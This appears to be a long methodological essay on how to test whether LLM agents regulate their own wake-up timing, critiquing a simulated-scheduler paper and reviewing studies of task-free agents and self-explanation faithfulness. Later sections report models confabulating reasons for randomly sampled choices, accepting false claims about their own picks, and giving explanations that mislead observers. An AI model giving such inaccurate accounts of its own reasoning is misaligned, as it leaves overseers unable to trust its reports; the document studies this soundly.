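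Pooling all the agents' activity times into one record can hide a fixed rhythm in each agent. Eziz tested for the four-hour rhythm that commentators had attributed to Moltbook by checking whether events bunched at any point in a repeating four-hour cycle. The strength of bunching was 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost none. But thousands of agents could each act exactly every four hours, and their combined activity could still be spread evenly across the cycle if their timers started at different times. The period is also uncertain. Li gives at least four hours between checks, while Zerhoudi and colleagues quote an instruction for agents to check once 30 minutes have passed.

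### Predicting the next wake-up

The regularity of a schedule doesn't show whether an agent is using metacognition. An agent that regulates itself could keep a regular schedule if its state changed little, and an irregular schedule can arise without any self-monitoring. A better use of logs is to test what predicts the next wake-up, and whether the agent's own state improves the prediction after accounting for other explanations. This requires the operator to log the state of the task and some measure of the agent's state at each decision, in addition to the public timestamps.

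The analyst fits two models to predict the delay $D$. The baseline uses the clock $c$, the instructions $i$, and the state $w$ of the task and the world. The fuller model adds logged measures of the agent's own state $s$, such as its remaining budget or a confidence score it gave before choosing the delay.

The baseline should be as good as the analyst can make it, because any factor it omits can make the agent's state look important. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found that more than half of the Moltbook posts in their sample fell within six hours of the day, so the baseline should include hour of day. It should also include the date and version of the instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered old copies of Moltbook's instruction files and traced a halving of daily posts after 1 March to a redesign of the heartbeat file. An analyst who left out that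 change might see thousands of agents slow down at once and look for the cause in the agents' own states.

In a self-paced loop, the model's tool call contains the delay it requested, and the analyst can predict that number directly. With other agents it is easier to divide time into minutes and estimate the chance that the agent wakes in each minute, given that it hasn't woken yet:

$$h(t) = P(D = t \mid D \ge t,\ c, i, w, s).$$

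Statisticians call this a hazard model. It can account for changes in the task during the wait, such as a build finishing in the twelfth minute, and for runs that end while the agent is still asleep. Such a run still gives a minimum length for the wait, and discarding it would bias the estimates towards short waits. Eziz used a related approach for replies on Moltbook, with one model for whether a comment ever gets a reply and separate measurements of how fast the reply comes. Only about 10% of comments got a direct reply, but half of those replies came within five seconds. Separating whether from when also suits an agent on a heartbeat, because the timer sets when it wakes and the agent chooses only whether to act.

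The analyst then tests both models on runs that neither has seen. These must be whole runs, because neighbouring wake-ups in one run have so much in common that a model could succeed by recognising the run. If $q_0$ is the baseline's probability for the delay that actually occurred and $q_1$ is the fuller model's, the average gain over $n$ delays is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{q_1(D_j \mid c_j, i_j, w_j, s_j)}{q_0(D_j \mid c_j, i_j, w_j)}.$$

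Suppose the agent watching a build always waits either 4 or 40 minutes, and the baseline can do no better than 50% for each. The fuller model gives 80% to the long wait when the budget is low and 80% to the short wait when it is ample, and on new runs it is right 80% of the time. The gain is then

$$0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28$$

bits per decision, out of a possible 1. If the budget were irrelevant, the gain on new runs would be about zero, or slightly negative because the fuller model had fitted noise.

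A gain of zero shows only that these measures of state don't help this model predict the delay. The agent might still respond to something nobody logged, such as its confidence in a repair, which is harder to log than its token count.

### Shuffled data and common causes

A small positive gain could be due to chance. To check, the analyst can keep every delay in place, shuffle the state readings among the wake-ups, refit the model and compute the gain again. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a distribution of the gains that arise when state and delay are not linked. If the real gain exceeds nearly all of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

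Shuffling everything at once is too lenient a test, though, because it also breaks the link between state and task. A state reading that is only a proxy for the task would pass. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* uses a stricter version. The study had found correlations between agents and their owners on traits such as sentiment and style, and shared topics were a possible explanation. To test this, the study sorted the pairs into up to 64 groups, according to which of six topics came up, and randomly reassigned agents to owners only within each group. Of the 30 traits that had shown a significant correlation, 28 remained significant when compared with 1,000 such reshuffles, so shared topics couldn't account for those 28.

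For a scheduler, one would shuffle state readings only among wake-ups with the same instructions, a similar hour and the same progress on the build. Drift during a run can still mislead the test. Budgets shrink and context windows fill, while delays may lengthen simply because the later stages of a build are slower. Two series that each drift will appear related even if neither affects the other, and shuffling single readings removes the drift along with any real link. Exchanging whole histories of state between runs of the same task is safer because it preserves the drift.

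A result that passes all these checks is still a correlation. Suppose the server that runs the builds is unreliable. Its faults raise the agent's error count by making tool calls fail, and they lengthen the agent's waits by slowing the builds. Unless the log records the server's condition, the error count will predict the delay on unseen runs and outperform every shuffle, even if the agent ignores its errors. A log with too little detail causes the same problem. If it records only "running" when the agent could see a progress bar at 10%, anything in the agent's state that correlates with progress will be credited with the progress bar's effect on the delay.

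Delays can also affect the budget, because a wait that outlasts the prompt cache uses up more of it. Recording the state just before each decision ensures that the resulting delay can't affect the recorded budget, but earlier waits still can.

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* describes its conclusion as "one of consistency, not proof" because an owner could have written topics, style and values into a single private configuration file, and shuffling public posts would not reveal it. Similarly, a scheduler's harness might have a hidden rule that lengthens the wait as the context window fills. The agent's state would then predict delays that the model did not choose.

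## A scheduler trained on an invented daily routine

The logs of real agents rarely record everything that influenced a schedule. A researcher can avoid this problem by writing rules that generate an invented log, because they then know what caused every entry. Hong Su's *Simulating Human Cognition* uses such a log to evaluate a scheduler meant to give language model agents "proactive, adaptive, and continuous self-regulation". The reported scores look good, but none measures self-regulation.

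### The proposal and the experiment

Su proposes a timer that ticks at fixed or adaptive intervals. At tick $k$ a learned policy $\pi$, with adjustable parameters $\Theta$, picks the next activity:

$$a_k = \pi(s_k^{\text{int}}, s_k^{\text{env}}; \Theta).$$

Here $s_k^{\text{env}}$ describes the surroundings and $s_k^{\text{int}}$ describes the system itself, including its pending tasks, free memory and computing resources. Su also wants the system to sense its own contradictions and confidence. The activities include planning, criticism, recall and "dreaming", in which an idle system ignores outside input, reorganises its memories and replays past events with changes. After each activity, the system scores the outcome, partly on external success and partly on how well its thinking went, and makes that activity more or less likely in similar conditions.

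A working version could well count as metacognition. In one of Su's examples, a system short of power puts off dreaming and does essential maintenance instead, so monitoring affects control. Su also fairly criticizes many existing agents for reflecting only after an error or at the end of a task.

The experiment tested something much simpler, using 1,800 days that Su generated for an imaginary person. Each hour had one activity: idling, executing a task, summarising experience, imagining the future, recalling the past or resting. Su chose the probabilities, which depended on the hour, the simulated weather and the preceding activities. For example, rest and idling were more likely late at night, and summarising was more likely after a run of task execution. Su attributes these patterns to cognitive psychology, but none of the paper's sixteen references is a study of how people spend their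 days.

A small neural network then learned to continue the record. It encoded each of the three previous days using long short-term memory (LSTM), a design that processes a sequence one step at a time. An attention mechanism weighted the encoded information, and a decoder produced the next day's 24 activities. Su tested the network on the last 270 days.

| In the proposal | In the experiment |
|---|---|
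| A language model agent | None |
| Readings of resources, contradictions and confidence | Hour, weather, temperature and past activities |
| A choice at every tick, based on the current state | A forecast of 24 entries from three earlier days |
| Feedback from outcomes | No outcomes in the data |
| New activities that the system creates and evaluates | One new activity that Su adds to the generator |

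The preceding activity is the closest thing to an internal state in the data, and any observer could read it from the log. In this record, "executing a task" has no level of difficulty and can't go wrong, so monitoring has nothing to detect.

### Coverage and entropy

Su reports that the network predicted all six activities at least once over the 6,480 test hours. Its predictions had an entropy of 2.31 bits, compared with 2.35 for the invented record. The network correctly identified 78.3% of the hours spent idling or imagining the future, the two rarest activities.

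Entropy here measures how evenly the activities share the hours. If activity $a$ appears $n_a$ times among $N$ predictions, then

$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{6} \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2\frac{n_a}{N},$$

which is 0 if one activity fills every hour and about 2.58 if all six are equally common. Su concludes from the close match that the network preserves the "natural uncertainty and diversity of human thinking patterns".

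But the formula contains only counts. Shuffling all 6,480 predictions, so that rest moved to noon and task execution to three in the morning, would leave every $n_a$ the same, with coverage still at six out of six and entropy at 2.31 bits. Entropy would also stay the same if "rest" and "execute a task" swapped names throughout. So neither number measures timing, let alone judgement. They do rule out the failure Su was worried about, in which a network predicts "rest" for every hour.

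Two very crude schedulers would match the record's entropy at least as well as the network did. One is a six-sided die weighted to the true frequencies and rolled every hour. Over 6,480 rolls its entropy would typically fall within about 0.01 bits of 2.35, whereas the network missed by 0.04. The other is a fixed timetable that repeats every day:

- nine hours of rest
- five hours of task execution
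- three hours of summarising
- three hours of recall
- two hours of idling
- two hours of imagining the future

Its entropy is 2.35 bits and it covers all six activities. It is also a perfect example of a fixed pattern.

Computing the entropy separately for each hour of the day would distinguish the timetable from the die. The timetable would score 0, because the hour determines the activity, and the die would stay close to 2.35. *Dynamic predictability and activity-location contexts in human mobility* (Poudyal, Pacheco and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a single overall figure can miss, using check-ins from three location-sharing services. Entropy based only on how often people visited each place was about 6 bits, and accounting for the order of visits lowered it to about 5. The corresponding ceiling on how often an ideal algorithm could guess the next place rose from about 20% to 40%.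 When one service's records were split into the 168 hours of the week, the ceiling ranged from 50% to 85%, although part of that rise occurs because people visit fewer different places within any one hour.

An entropy measure that accounts for the order of events can still miss a timetable. *A refined maximum predictability for next location prediction with fusion knowledge* gives the example of a route like a postal worker's, which returns to one place at a fixed time between visits to different addresses. Each return is completely predictable from the time of day, but a measure based on the sequence of places ignores the time.

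### Why recall needs a lookup table

Recall does depend on timing, because it compares each prediction with the true entry for the same hour. It is the share of an activity's true occurrences that the network found:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}.$$

The formula doesn't count false alarms, so a network that predicted idling for every hour would have 100% recall for idling. *PM-Bench* tests whether agents carry out delayed tasks at the right moment. Liu and Gabriel (2026) warn there that recall alone could reward an agent for acting at every step, and their main score also penalises actions that weren't due. Su reports neither precision (the share of predictions of a given activity that were right) nor overall accuracy, although both could be calculated from the saved table of predicted and true activities that produced the recall figure.

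The 78.3% also needs a baseline. The obvious one is a lookup table that predicts the same schedule every day, using the most common activity at each hour of the training days. *Creating Full Individual-level Location Timelines from Sparse Social Media Data* (2017) used a similar baseline for location, predicting that each person would be at their most frequent location for a given hour.

Suppose that idling fills the hours starting at 03:00 and 04:00 on 80% of the 270 test days, and occurs another 120 times at scattered hours. If the training days look similar, the table predicts idling at 03:00 and 04:00 every day. It gets $0.8 \times 540 = 432$ hits and 120 misses, so its recall is

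$$\frac{432}{432 + 120} \approx 78.3\%.$$

In this example, the table's score matches Su's reported figure without using the weather, the previous three days or a neural network. But if imagining the future weren't the most common activity at any hour, the table would never predict it and score 0% on it, which would make the network's figure far more impressive. Su doesn't publish the hourly probabilities, so readers can't tell which case applies.

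There is some reason to expect the table to do well, because Su's generator picks each activity partly at random, and today's random choices can't be predicted from the previous three days. Apart from any hints from the season and recent weather, the network can find most occurrences of a rare activity only if that activity usually happens at certain hours or if the network predicts it too often. The table's results would show whether the first explanation holds, and the network's precision would show whether the second does.

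Su also asked whether several days of history improve prediction and whether the network gives recent days more weight. The paper reports no comparison with a shorter history and no attention weights, so both questions remain unanswered.

A better analysis would separate the regular part of a routine from the variation around it. Qin, Verkasalo and colleagues (*Patterns, Entropy, and Predictability of Human Mobility and Life*, 2012) computed entropy before and after sorting each person's days into recurring patterns, so they could subtract the patterns' contribution. Only the variation that remains could reflect a scheduler's response to its own state.

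### The seventh activity

The abstract of *Simulating Human Cognition* says the approach "can autonomously integrate new thinking modules". To demonstrate this, Su added a seventh activity, "Recalling What is Important for Current", to the generator. It could occur only between hours 12 and 14, in sunny weather above 28°C. Its probability rose by about 0.12 under those conditions, and once it occurred, it became more likely in the hours that followed. Su then retrained the network on the new record.

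Su reports the result for a single example day. The new activity occurs at hour 12 in the record, but the network places it at hour 16. Su takes this as a sign that the network "recognizes the context where such a cognitive activity is appropriate" and is still learning the exact timing.

But the time of day is part of the context, and hour 16 is outside the range Su's rule allows. On the example day, the network missed the new activity's only true occurrence and added a false one, so its recall and precision for that activity were both zero. Su also notes in the network's favour that the activity appears once in both schedules, but this is another count that would stay the same if the day's predictions were shuffled.

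The network may not have had the information it needed to recognise the context. The rule depends on the weather of the day being predicted, but the paper describes a forecast from the three previous days and doesn't mention supplying the new day's weather. Three hot, sunny days in a row would at best hint at the new day's weather. One example can't settle what the network learned, but it would help to count, over all 270 test days, how often the network predicted the activity when the rule allowed it and how often when the rule didn't.

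The proposal describes a system that generates a new activity from its own experience, judges whether it is useful and decides whether to keep it. In the experiment, Su did the adapting by choosing the activity, writing its conditions, generating the data and retraining the network. This shows at most that a network can learn a seventh category when someone supplies labelled examples.

### When the author writes the routine

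Su's argument that the scheduler is human-like is circular. Su built assumptions about human thinking into the data generator, then presented the network's agreement with them as evidence. Training a network on generated data and testing it on later data from the same generator is normal, but it shows only whether the network can learn that kind of pattern. The same network could also have learned a different routine, such as dreaming at noon in windy weather, and might have scored just as well.

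If the network had learned Su's rules perfectly, its schedule would depend on the hour, the weather and the preceding activities. Confidence and errors would not affect it, because neither the rules nor the data include them. Learning this routine more accurately therefore brings the network closer to a fixed pattern.

Using real diaries would remove the circularity, but the test would still measure only imitation. A person may rest at three in the afternoon because they have noticed they are making mistakes. A network trained on the diary can learn to schedule rest at three as a habit, without any access to its own mistakes or the person's.

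### What invented data can do

Before applying a test to a real agent, a researcher can simulate a scheduler that responds to its own state by a known amount and check whether the test detects the link. For example, the scheduler might choose a long wait 80% of the time when its budget is low and 20% of the time when its budget is ample. If its choices are otherwise independent, a standard comparison of two proportions at the 5% level will detect the difference in about 80% of simulated logs with ten wake-ups in each state. If the difference is only 60% against 40%, detecting it equally often requires nearly 100 wake-ups in each state. The researcher can use these results to estimate roughly how long a real log has to be.

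The researcher should also simulate schedulers that ignore their own state, because a test that finds self-regulation in every scheduler is useless. At least one of these simulations should include a common cause, such as an unreliable build server that both lengthens the waits and lowers confidence. If the test passes all these checks, a positive or negative result from a real agent would be some evidence about whether that agent monitors itself, though the checks alone wouldn't show that any real agent does.

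An invented setting can also be used to test real agents. Liu and Gabriel wrote a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 scored tasks, some of which became due only after a change that the agent had to check for. Because they wrote the week, they know when each task is due, but they didn't script the behaviour of the eight language models they tested. The average score was 60.0% with no heartbeat (a recurring reminder to consider checking hidden information), 65.1% when the model could switch one on and choose its interval, and 57.8% with an automatic reminder every 30 minutes. The automatic reminders led to 489 actions that weren't due, compared with 178 under the optional heartbeat.

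Those scores aren't evidence of metacognition, since a model could choose a good interval without monitoring itself. The advantage over no heartbeat comes largely from one small model, Qwen3-8B, whose score rose from 42.0% to 71.9%. Without that model, the average gain falls from 5.1 percentage points to about 1.5. Still, the scores measure what language models did, and the optional heartbeat could have scored worse.

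To make Su's claim testable, a new version of the study would need at least the following:

1. **A baseline for imitation.** Su would score the hour-of-day table on the same test days and report accuracy and precision alongside recall. The existing data are enough for this.
2. **A running agent.** A language model would carry out the activities, which would have costs and could fail.
3. **A record of the agent's state.** Before each choice, the harness would log the quantities that Su's proposal names, such as resource use, contradictions and confidence.
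4. **Changes to that state alone.** Su would vary it while keeping the hour, instructions and task the same, and would also run the scheduler with the state readings removed.
5. **Outcomes.** Su would compare the agent's results with those of a fixed schedule that has the same number of activities, to see whether the choices help.
6. **Repeated runs.** Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLiveGym*, ran agents through weeks of recorded news and market data under three wake-up mechanisms and scored the outcomes. Among the strongest models, differences between repeated runs of the same setup made up the largest share of the variation in scores on every task.
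7. **Adaptation by the system.** The scheduler would have to propose a new activity, try it and decide whether to keep it, without Su editing the routine it learns from.

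## What agents do, and say about it, when they have no task

An agent watching a build always has something external to react to, which makes it hard to tell whether its own state affects its timing. Several researchers have removed the task and recorded what the agents did. Some agents started projects, some ran experiments on themselves, and some said they were resting. The agents' written instructions and habits learned in training explain much of this behavior, although it looks more like self-direction than anything in a build log.

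### Eighteen runs without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." The agent's memory lasted the whole run, and it could message a human operator, who usually only replied. At the end of each cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, which became the input to the next cycle.

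Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven runs the agent gave itself a project. For example, one agent using o3 designed a new version of an ant-inspired search algorithm and wrote a program to test it. In four runs the agent experimented on itself, and in the other seven it reflected on its own nature.

| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Projects | Projects | Projects |
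| o3 | Projects | Projects | Projects |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Own nature | Own nature | Own nature |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Own nature | Self-experiments | Self-experiments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Own nature | Self-experiments | Own nature |
| Grok 4 | Own nature | Self-experiments | Projects |

None of these agents controlled its own timing, because the harness started each cycle as soon as the previous one ended and stopped the run after the tenth. The study is therefore about how agents fill their time, but we can still ask, as we would of a scheduler, whether the behaviour responds to the agent's state or would have happened anyway.

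### Habits that can still respond to state

The table suggests that an agent's habit comes from its model. If the 18 labels were assigned to the six models at random, three or more models would get the same label in all their runs only about 1.2% of the time. It is less clear how stable each model's behavior is, because Szeider kept the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's word choice, at 0.2 or lower. Low temperatures make repeated runs more alike, so three matching runs are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, Grok 4 ran at a temperature of 0 and showed all three patterns.

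Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and architecture rather than self-awareness. Later work on recurring themes mostly supports this. For *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models, using prompts that named no topic and gave the models very little to respond to. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time, while DeepSeek's models often produced religious text.

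Themes also persist when models read their own output. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate each other on 20 topics, usually for 20 turns. Whatever the topic, each model's final responses formed a cluster distinct from the other models' clusters. The clusters remained when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones. They also describe Anthropic's finding that conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols in more than 90% of cases. An agent that rereads its own notes is in a similar loop. The loop's design also matters. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) reports that repeated paraphrasing can narrow the range of meanings in a text, while repeated negation can widen it.

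Models can learn habits in training that their developers didn't intend. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models free time, then wrote questions to elicit the kind of text they had produced. When the models could choose which questions to answer, nearly all of them preferred these to the others. Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain this preference.

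A stable habit can still respond to the agent's state within a run. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), thirteen agents using Claude Opus 4.7 each spent 30 hours on a separate copy of a simulated island. Every hour the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island but kept the agent's memory files. One agent drew a figure on the ground with blocks in 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of a session it looked through its list of past figures and chose one that wasn't on it, so its choice depended on what it had already done, even though the theme stayed the same. This is self-monitoring only in the weak sense, because anyone could have read the same list.

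The theme may have come from the agent's memory. This agent had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never got onto a raised platform. The other twelve agents used the same model, but they recorded a technique for jumping onto platforms and spent their time on a wider range of activities. A single mistaken note can apparently shape the rest of a run, so a stable pattern within one run isn't necessarily a habit of the model.

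### What the prompt and the memory contribute

Szeider's prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and included the words "You exist in cycles", which is a fairly direct invitation to write about its own existence. In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent studied or reflected on itself. The operator's replies could also set the subject. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the aim was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

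Three controls would help separate these influences: rewording the prompt, giving an agent the memory from another run, and extending the runs. Szeider used none of them and lists the short runs as a limitation. Studies from 2026 fill some of the gaps.

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models folders of invented public-service records and up to 50 turns. In 1,800 runs the prompt set no task, and one version said only "Do what you want." In 80.3% of these runs the agent wrote no file and ran until the turn or time limit. Most agents kept reading the records, often rereading them. The difference from Szeider's busy agents could come from the prompt, the tools or the models, many of which were small.

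Kozachek and Srivastava also reworded their prompts for two of the small models. Each model kept producing its usual kind of output, but the frequency varied widely. Llama-3.1-8B produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the scenario. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, 0% under one rewording and 100% under another. These percentages are rough because each wording had only ten runs, but a change from none to all is hard to attribute to chance. A statement that sounds like an agent noticing it is stuck can therefore depend on a few words in the prompt.

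Unlike Szeider's agents, these could end their own runs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and stopped at turn 9. Mistral Small, given the same prompt, repeated itself for all 50 turns. Stopping is a scheduling decision, but one run of each model can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4 registered that it had finished or tends to stop after reading everything.

Cloos and colleagues ran agents for much longer and tested the effect of the prompt. Their main prompt came with a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored. They ran five more agents without that file and with a much shorter prompt, and the range of activities was not clearly different. Changing the model had a larger effect, as agents using GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things.

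Some of the island agents also appeared to take breaks. Whenever an agent ended its turn, the harness sent a message asking it to continue. After building a spiral galaxy from blocks, one agent wrote that it was "Resting on the edge of my galaxy" and answered the next messages with a single dot. The system prompt had warned against wasting time in "an endless response loop" with the automatic message, and a dot is about the shortest possible reply, so the agent may have been following that warning rather than pacing itself. The shorter prompt left out the warning, so comparing how much agents rested under the two prompts would help test this. Cloos and colleagues discuss only the range of activities.

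Labels such as "spontaneous" need the same scrutiny. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six long-running agents on the chat service Discord and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. The share of such messages grew to a majority. This definition includes messages sent because a heartbeat woke the agent. The share would also rise if people wrote to the agents less often.

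None of these studies put the memory from one task-free run into another. Cloos and colleagues came closest by erasing entries from memory files, but they measured performance on set goals. Removing every mention of how to make extra blocks cut one agent's typical score from six towers to two. Since notes have this much effect on later behaviour, swapping them between models could be informative. If Claude Opus 4.1 began building software after receiving GPT-5's notes, the pattern would depend on the run's history, whereas a return to philosophy would suggest a habit of the model.

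### A failed prediction and a fluent explanation

One of Szeider's Gemini agents tested whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it began the cycle by reading the self-description it had saved in memory. It then wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to return to its core identity before acting. It concluded that it had predicted the wrong specific action but that the "meta-action was consistent with my nature".

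A simpler explanation is that Gemini runs used memory far more often than they messaged the operator, averaging 32 memory operations and 5.3 messages over ten cycles. Those averages are enough to predict a memory operation without a theory of the agent's identity. The agent's explanation also fits either outcome, because a message to the operator would have confirmed the prediction. The agent then sensibly made a broader prediction, that it would start with its memory next time, but the run ended before it could check.

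### When stated reasons match causes

The Gemini agent's explanation may have been wrong, but one episode can't show how often such explanations are wrong. Experiments can measure this if the researcher knows or controls what caused the choice.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers picked a model's choice by random sampling and then placed it in the conversation. The model's later preference matched that choice in about 99% of cases, and its explanations supported whichever option had been sampled. When the researchers supplied both a choice and a reason, the model reported the supplied reason. So a model can report a reason that is already in its context, but it can also produce one for a choice made by chance. If sampling gave one copy of the build-watching agent a 10-minute wait and another a 40-minute wait, each would probably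 explain its number convincingly.

Some models will defend a choice they didn't make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to pick the better of two responses, then calmly told them they had picked the other one. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six did so in 4.1% to 33.0%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its first answer contained no reasoning, so it seems to have been checking the claim against its earlier reasoning. Not all models depend on that text, since six caught nearly every switch without it. People missed 91% of the switches in a similar test.

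Wording can also change an agent's reports about its current state. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models a data submission task that rejected every attempt. With each tool call, the model had to rate its strain from 1 to 7. One tool did nothing to the task, but its description said it would reset the model's processing to a neutral state. Ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points right after the model used it, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A neutrally described tool had a smaller effect. Szeider notes that the ratings could be inaccurate, or could accurately track some internal state that the wording changes.

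The wording also affected how often Grok 4 paused to use the tool. It used the "reset" tool for 32.2% of its calls, compared with 10.0% for the neutral one, while GPT-5.1's rates were almost identical. The reset tool's description included an instruction to use it when the model noticed "elevated processing strain", so some of the difference may be plain instruction-following. A developer who names a waiting tool "rest" could get an agent that pauses more often and reports feeling better afterwards, but neither the pauses nor the reports would show that the agent had needed a rest.

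These results don't make stated reasons worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decision in a similar case. The observers were other language models, and the cases included medical diagnoses and moral dilemmas. If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the score is

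$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0},$$

or the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Explanations by the model itself also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which is some evidence of privileged access. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled every observer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

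None of these decisions was about timing, but a similar method could test the reason Claude Code prints beside each delay. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses two yes-or-no measures for a factor added to the prompt. Influence $I$ is 1 if the factor changes the decision, and mention $M$ is 1 if the explanation cites it. Over many cases, the correlation between $I$ and $M$ shows whether the explanations cite the factor when it changes the decision.

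Suppose an experimenter runs 100 pairs of build-watching agents and adds a notice about a low budget to one agent in each pair. The two agents' waits differ in 40 pairs. The agent with the notice mentions its budget in 30 of those 40 pairs and in 30 of the other 60. The correlation between mentioning the budget and a difference in waits is 0.25, so the stated reason contains some information about the cause, but not much. The experimenter would also need pairs in which neither agent gets the notice, to see how often waits differ by chance. Behavioural tests can avoid relying on the agents' explanations by measuring only the waits.

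### Headlong

Since August 2026, developers have been able to run a task-free agent with an open-source harness. Laude's *Headlong* (2026), written with MIT, describes a loop that repeatedly prompts a model to choose its next thought given its past thoughts. The agent has no checklist unless it writes one. Messages from people enter the stream of thoughts as observations, and the agent decides whether and when to answer.

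The harness still controls how often the agent thinks. When nobody is talking to the agent, the pause between thoughts doubles from 5 seconds to 10, then 20, and so on up to a limit. A new message removes the pause. In a log, this would look like the agent losing interest when left alone and perking up when someone speaks. People also provide the starting point. According to the *Headlong* README, the user gives the agent a name and personality, and a setup program creates its first thoughts.

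Laude's own agent, Audel, did useful work without a request. On 5 August it built a background process to bring relevant memories into its thoughts. Later that night, with nobody talking to it, Audel checked the process and found that it had never retrieved a memory, because the code was looking for each new thought in the wrong place. Audel rewrote the code, noticed that its first edit had failed, tried again and confirmed that memories now appeared. The work took 48 minutes, and Laude merged the repair into the main program.

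The repair is good evidence that Audel can find and finish work on its own, but it is less clear why Audel went back at that moment. It may have registered doubt about its earlier test, or the model may just have a habit of rechecking code. Laude chose this episode as an illustration and doesn't report how often Audel rechecked things that were working.

Laude also reports a change in behaviour after repeated failures. Audel had been starting copies of itself to work on smaller problems, but a safety program killed any command that was silent for 30 seconds. Audel merged results from these copies 64 times in its first two days and only 12 times in the next twelve days. Laude attributes the drop to Audel learning that the copies would be killed. That is plausible, but killed copies return no results, so merges could be rare even if Audel kept starting copies. Counting how often Audel started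 them would show whether it tried less.

Laude says it has relied mainly on impressions to judge changes to Audel's memory, eagerness to reply and freedom to modify itself, and it invites ideas for measuring them. It does not report comparing Audel with the same model given the same memory and budget but woken by an ordinary timer.

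## Comparing the agent with fixed schedules

Running Laude's agent Audel on an ordinary timer would show how much its own timing matters, but the result would depend heavily on the timer. Almost any agent looks good next to a badly chosen schedule, and even an agent that monitors itself can lose to a well-chosen one. A better test would compare Audel with several schedules, from crude to very good, and measure how much of its advantage remains against each.

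### The build example in numbers

Suppose half of an agent's builds take 4 minutes and half take 40. Each check adds 1 point to a schedule's penalty, because it uses a call to the model. Each minute between the end of a build and the next check adds 0.5 points. Under every schedule, checking stops once a check shows that the build has finished.

With a constant interval of $\tau$ minutes, a build of length $L$ needs $n = \lceil L/\tau \rceil$ checks, and the cost is

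$$C = n + 0.5\,(n\tau - L).$$

At $\tau = 8$, a short build needs one check, which comes 4 minutes after the build finishes, for a cost of 3. A long build needs five checks with no delay, for a cost of 5, so the average is 4.0. At $\tau = 10$, both kinds of build cost 4, which gives the same average. No other constant interval does better. Checking every 4 minutes raises the average to 5.5 because of the long builds, and checking every 20 minutes raises it to 5.5 because of the short ones.

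A fixed timetable can have unequal gaps. If the harness checks at 4 minutes and then at 40, a short build needs one check and a long build needs two, for an average of 1.5. An agent that reads the build type at the start can check just once, at the right moment.

That agent saves 3.0 per build compared with the best constant interval. A two-entry timetable that ignores the kind of build already saves 2.5. The remaining 0.5 comes from reading the task, so self-monitoring explains none of the saving.

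The agent in the opening example checked after 4 minutes and again 40 minutes later, at 44 minutes. On these builds, its penalty would be 1 for a short build and 4 for a long one, or 2.5 on average. It would comfortably beat the best constant interval but do worse than the timetable. It would look far better compared with OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat, which has a penalty of 13.0 here.

### What each comparison can rule out

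| Schedule | Average cost | What an agent shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes, not tuned | 13.0 | Very little |
| Random waits of 4 or 40 minutes, equally often | 7.0 | When it uses each wait matters, as well as the mix of waits |
| Another run's wake times (a yoked schedule) | 5.75 | Its timing suits its own run, including its own build |
| Best constant interval | 4.0 | Uneven gaps or adaptation help |
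| Best fixed timetable | 1.5 | It uses something that differs between runs |
| Hour-of-day table | 1.0 to 1.5 | It uses more than the clock |
| If-then rule on the build type | 1.0 | It uses more than the rule does |
| Ideal scheduler with full information | 1.0 | Nothing can beat it |

The constant interval has to be tuned. Liu and Gabriel's automatic reminder fired every 30 minutes and did worse than no reminder, but another interval might have done better. Su's study of an invented routine had no baselines of this kind.

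The random schedule should draw its waits from those the agent chose. The agent that reads the build type waits 4 minutes half the time and 40 minutes half the time. Choosing between the same two waits by coin flip results in a penalty seven times as large, so the agent's advantage can't come from its mix of waits alone.

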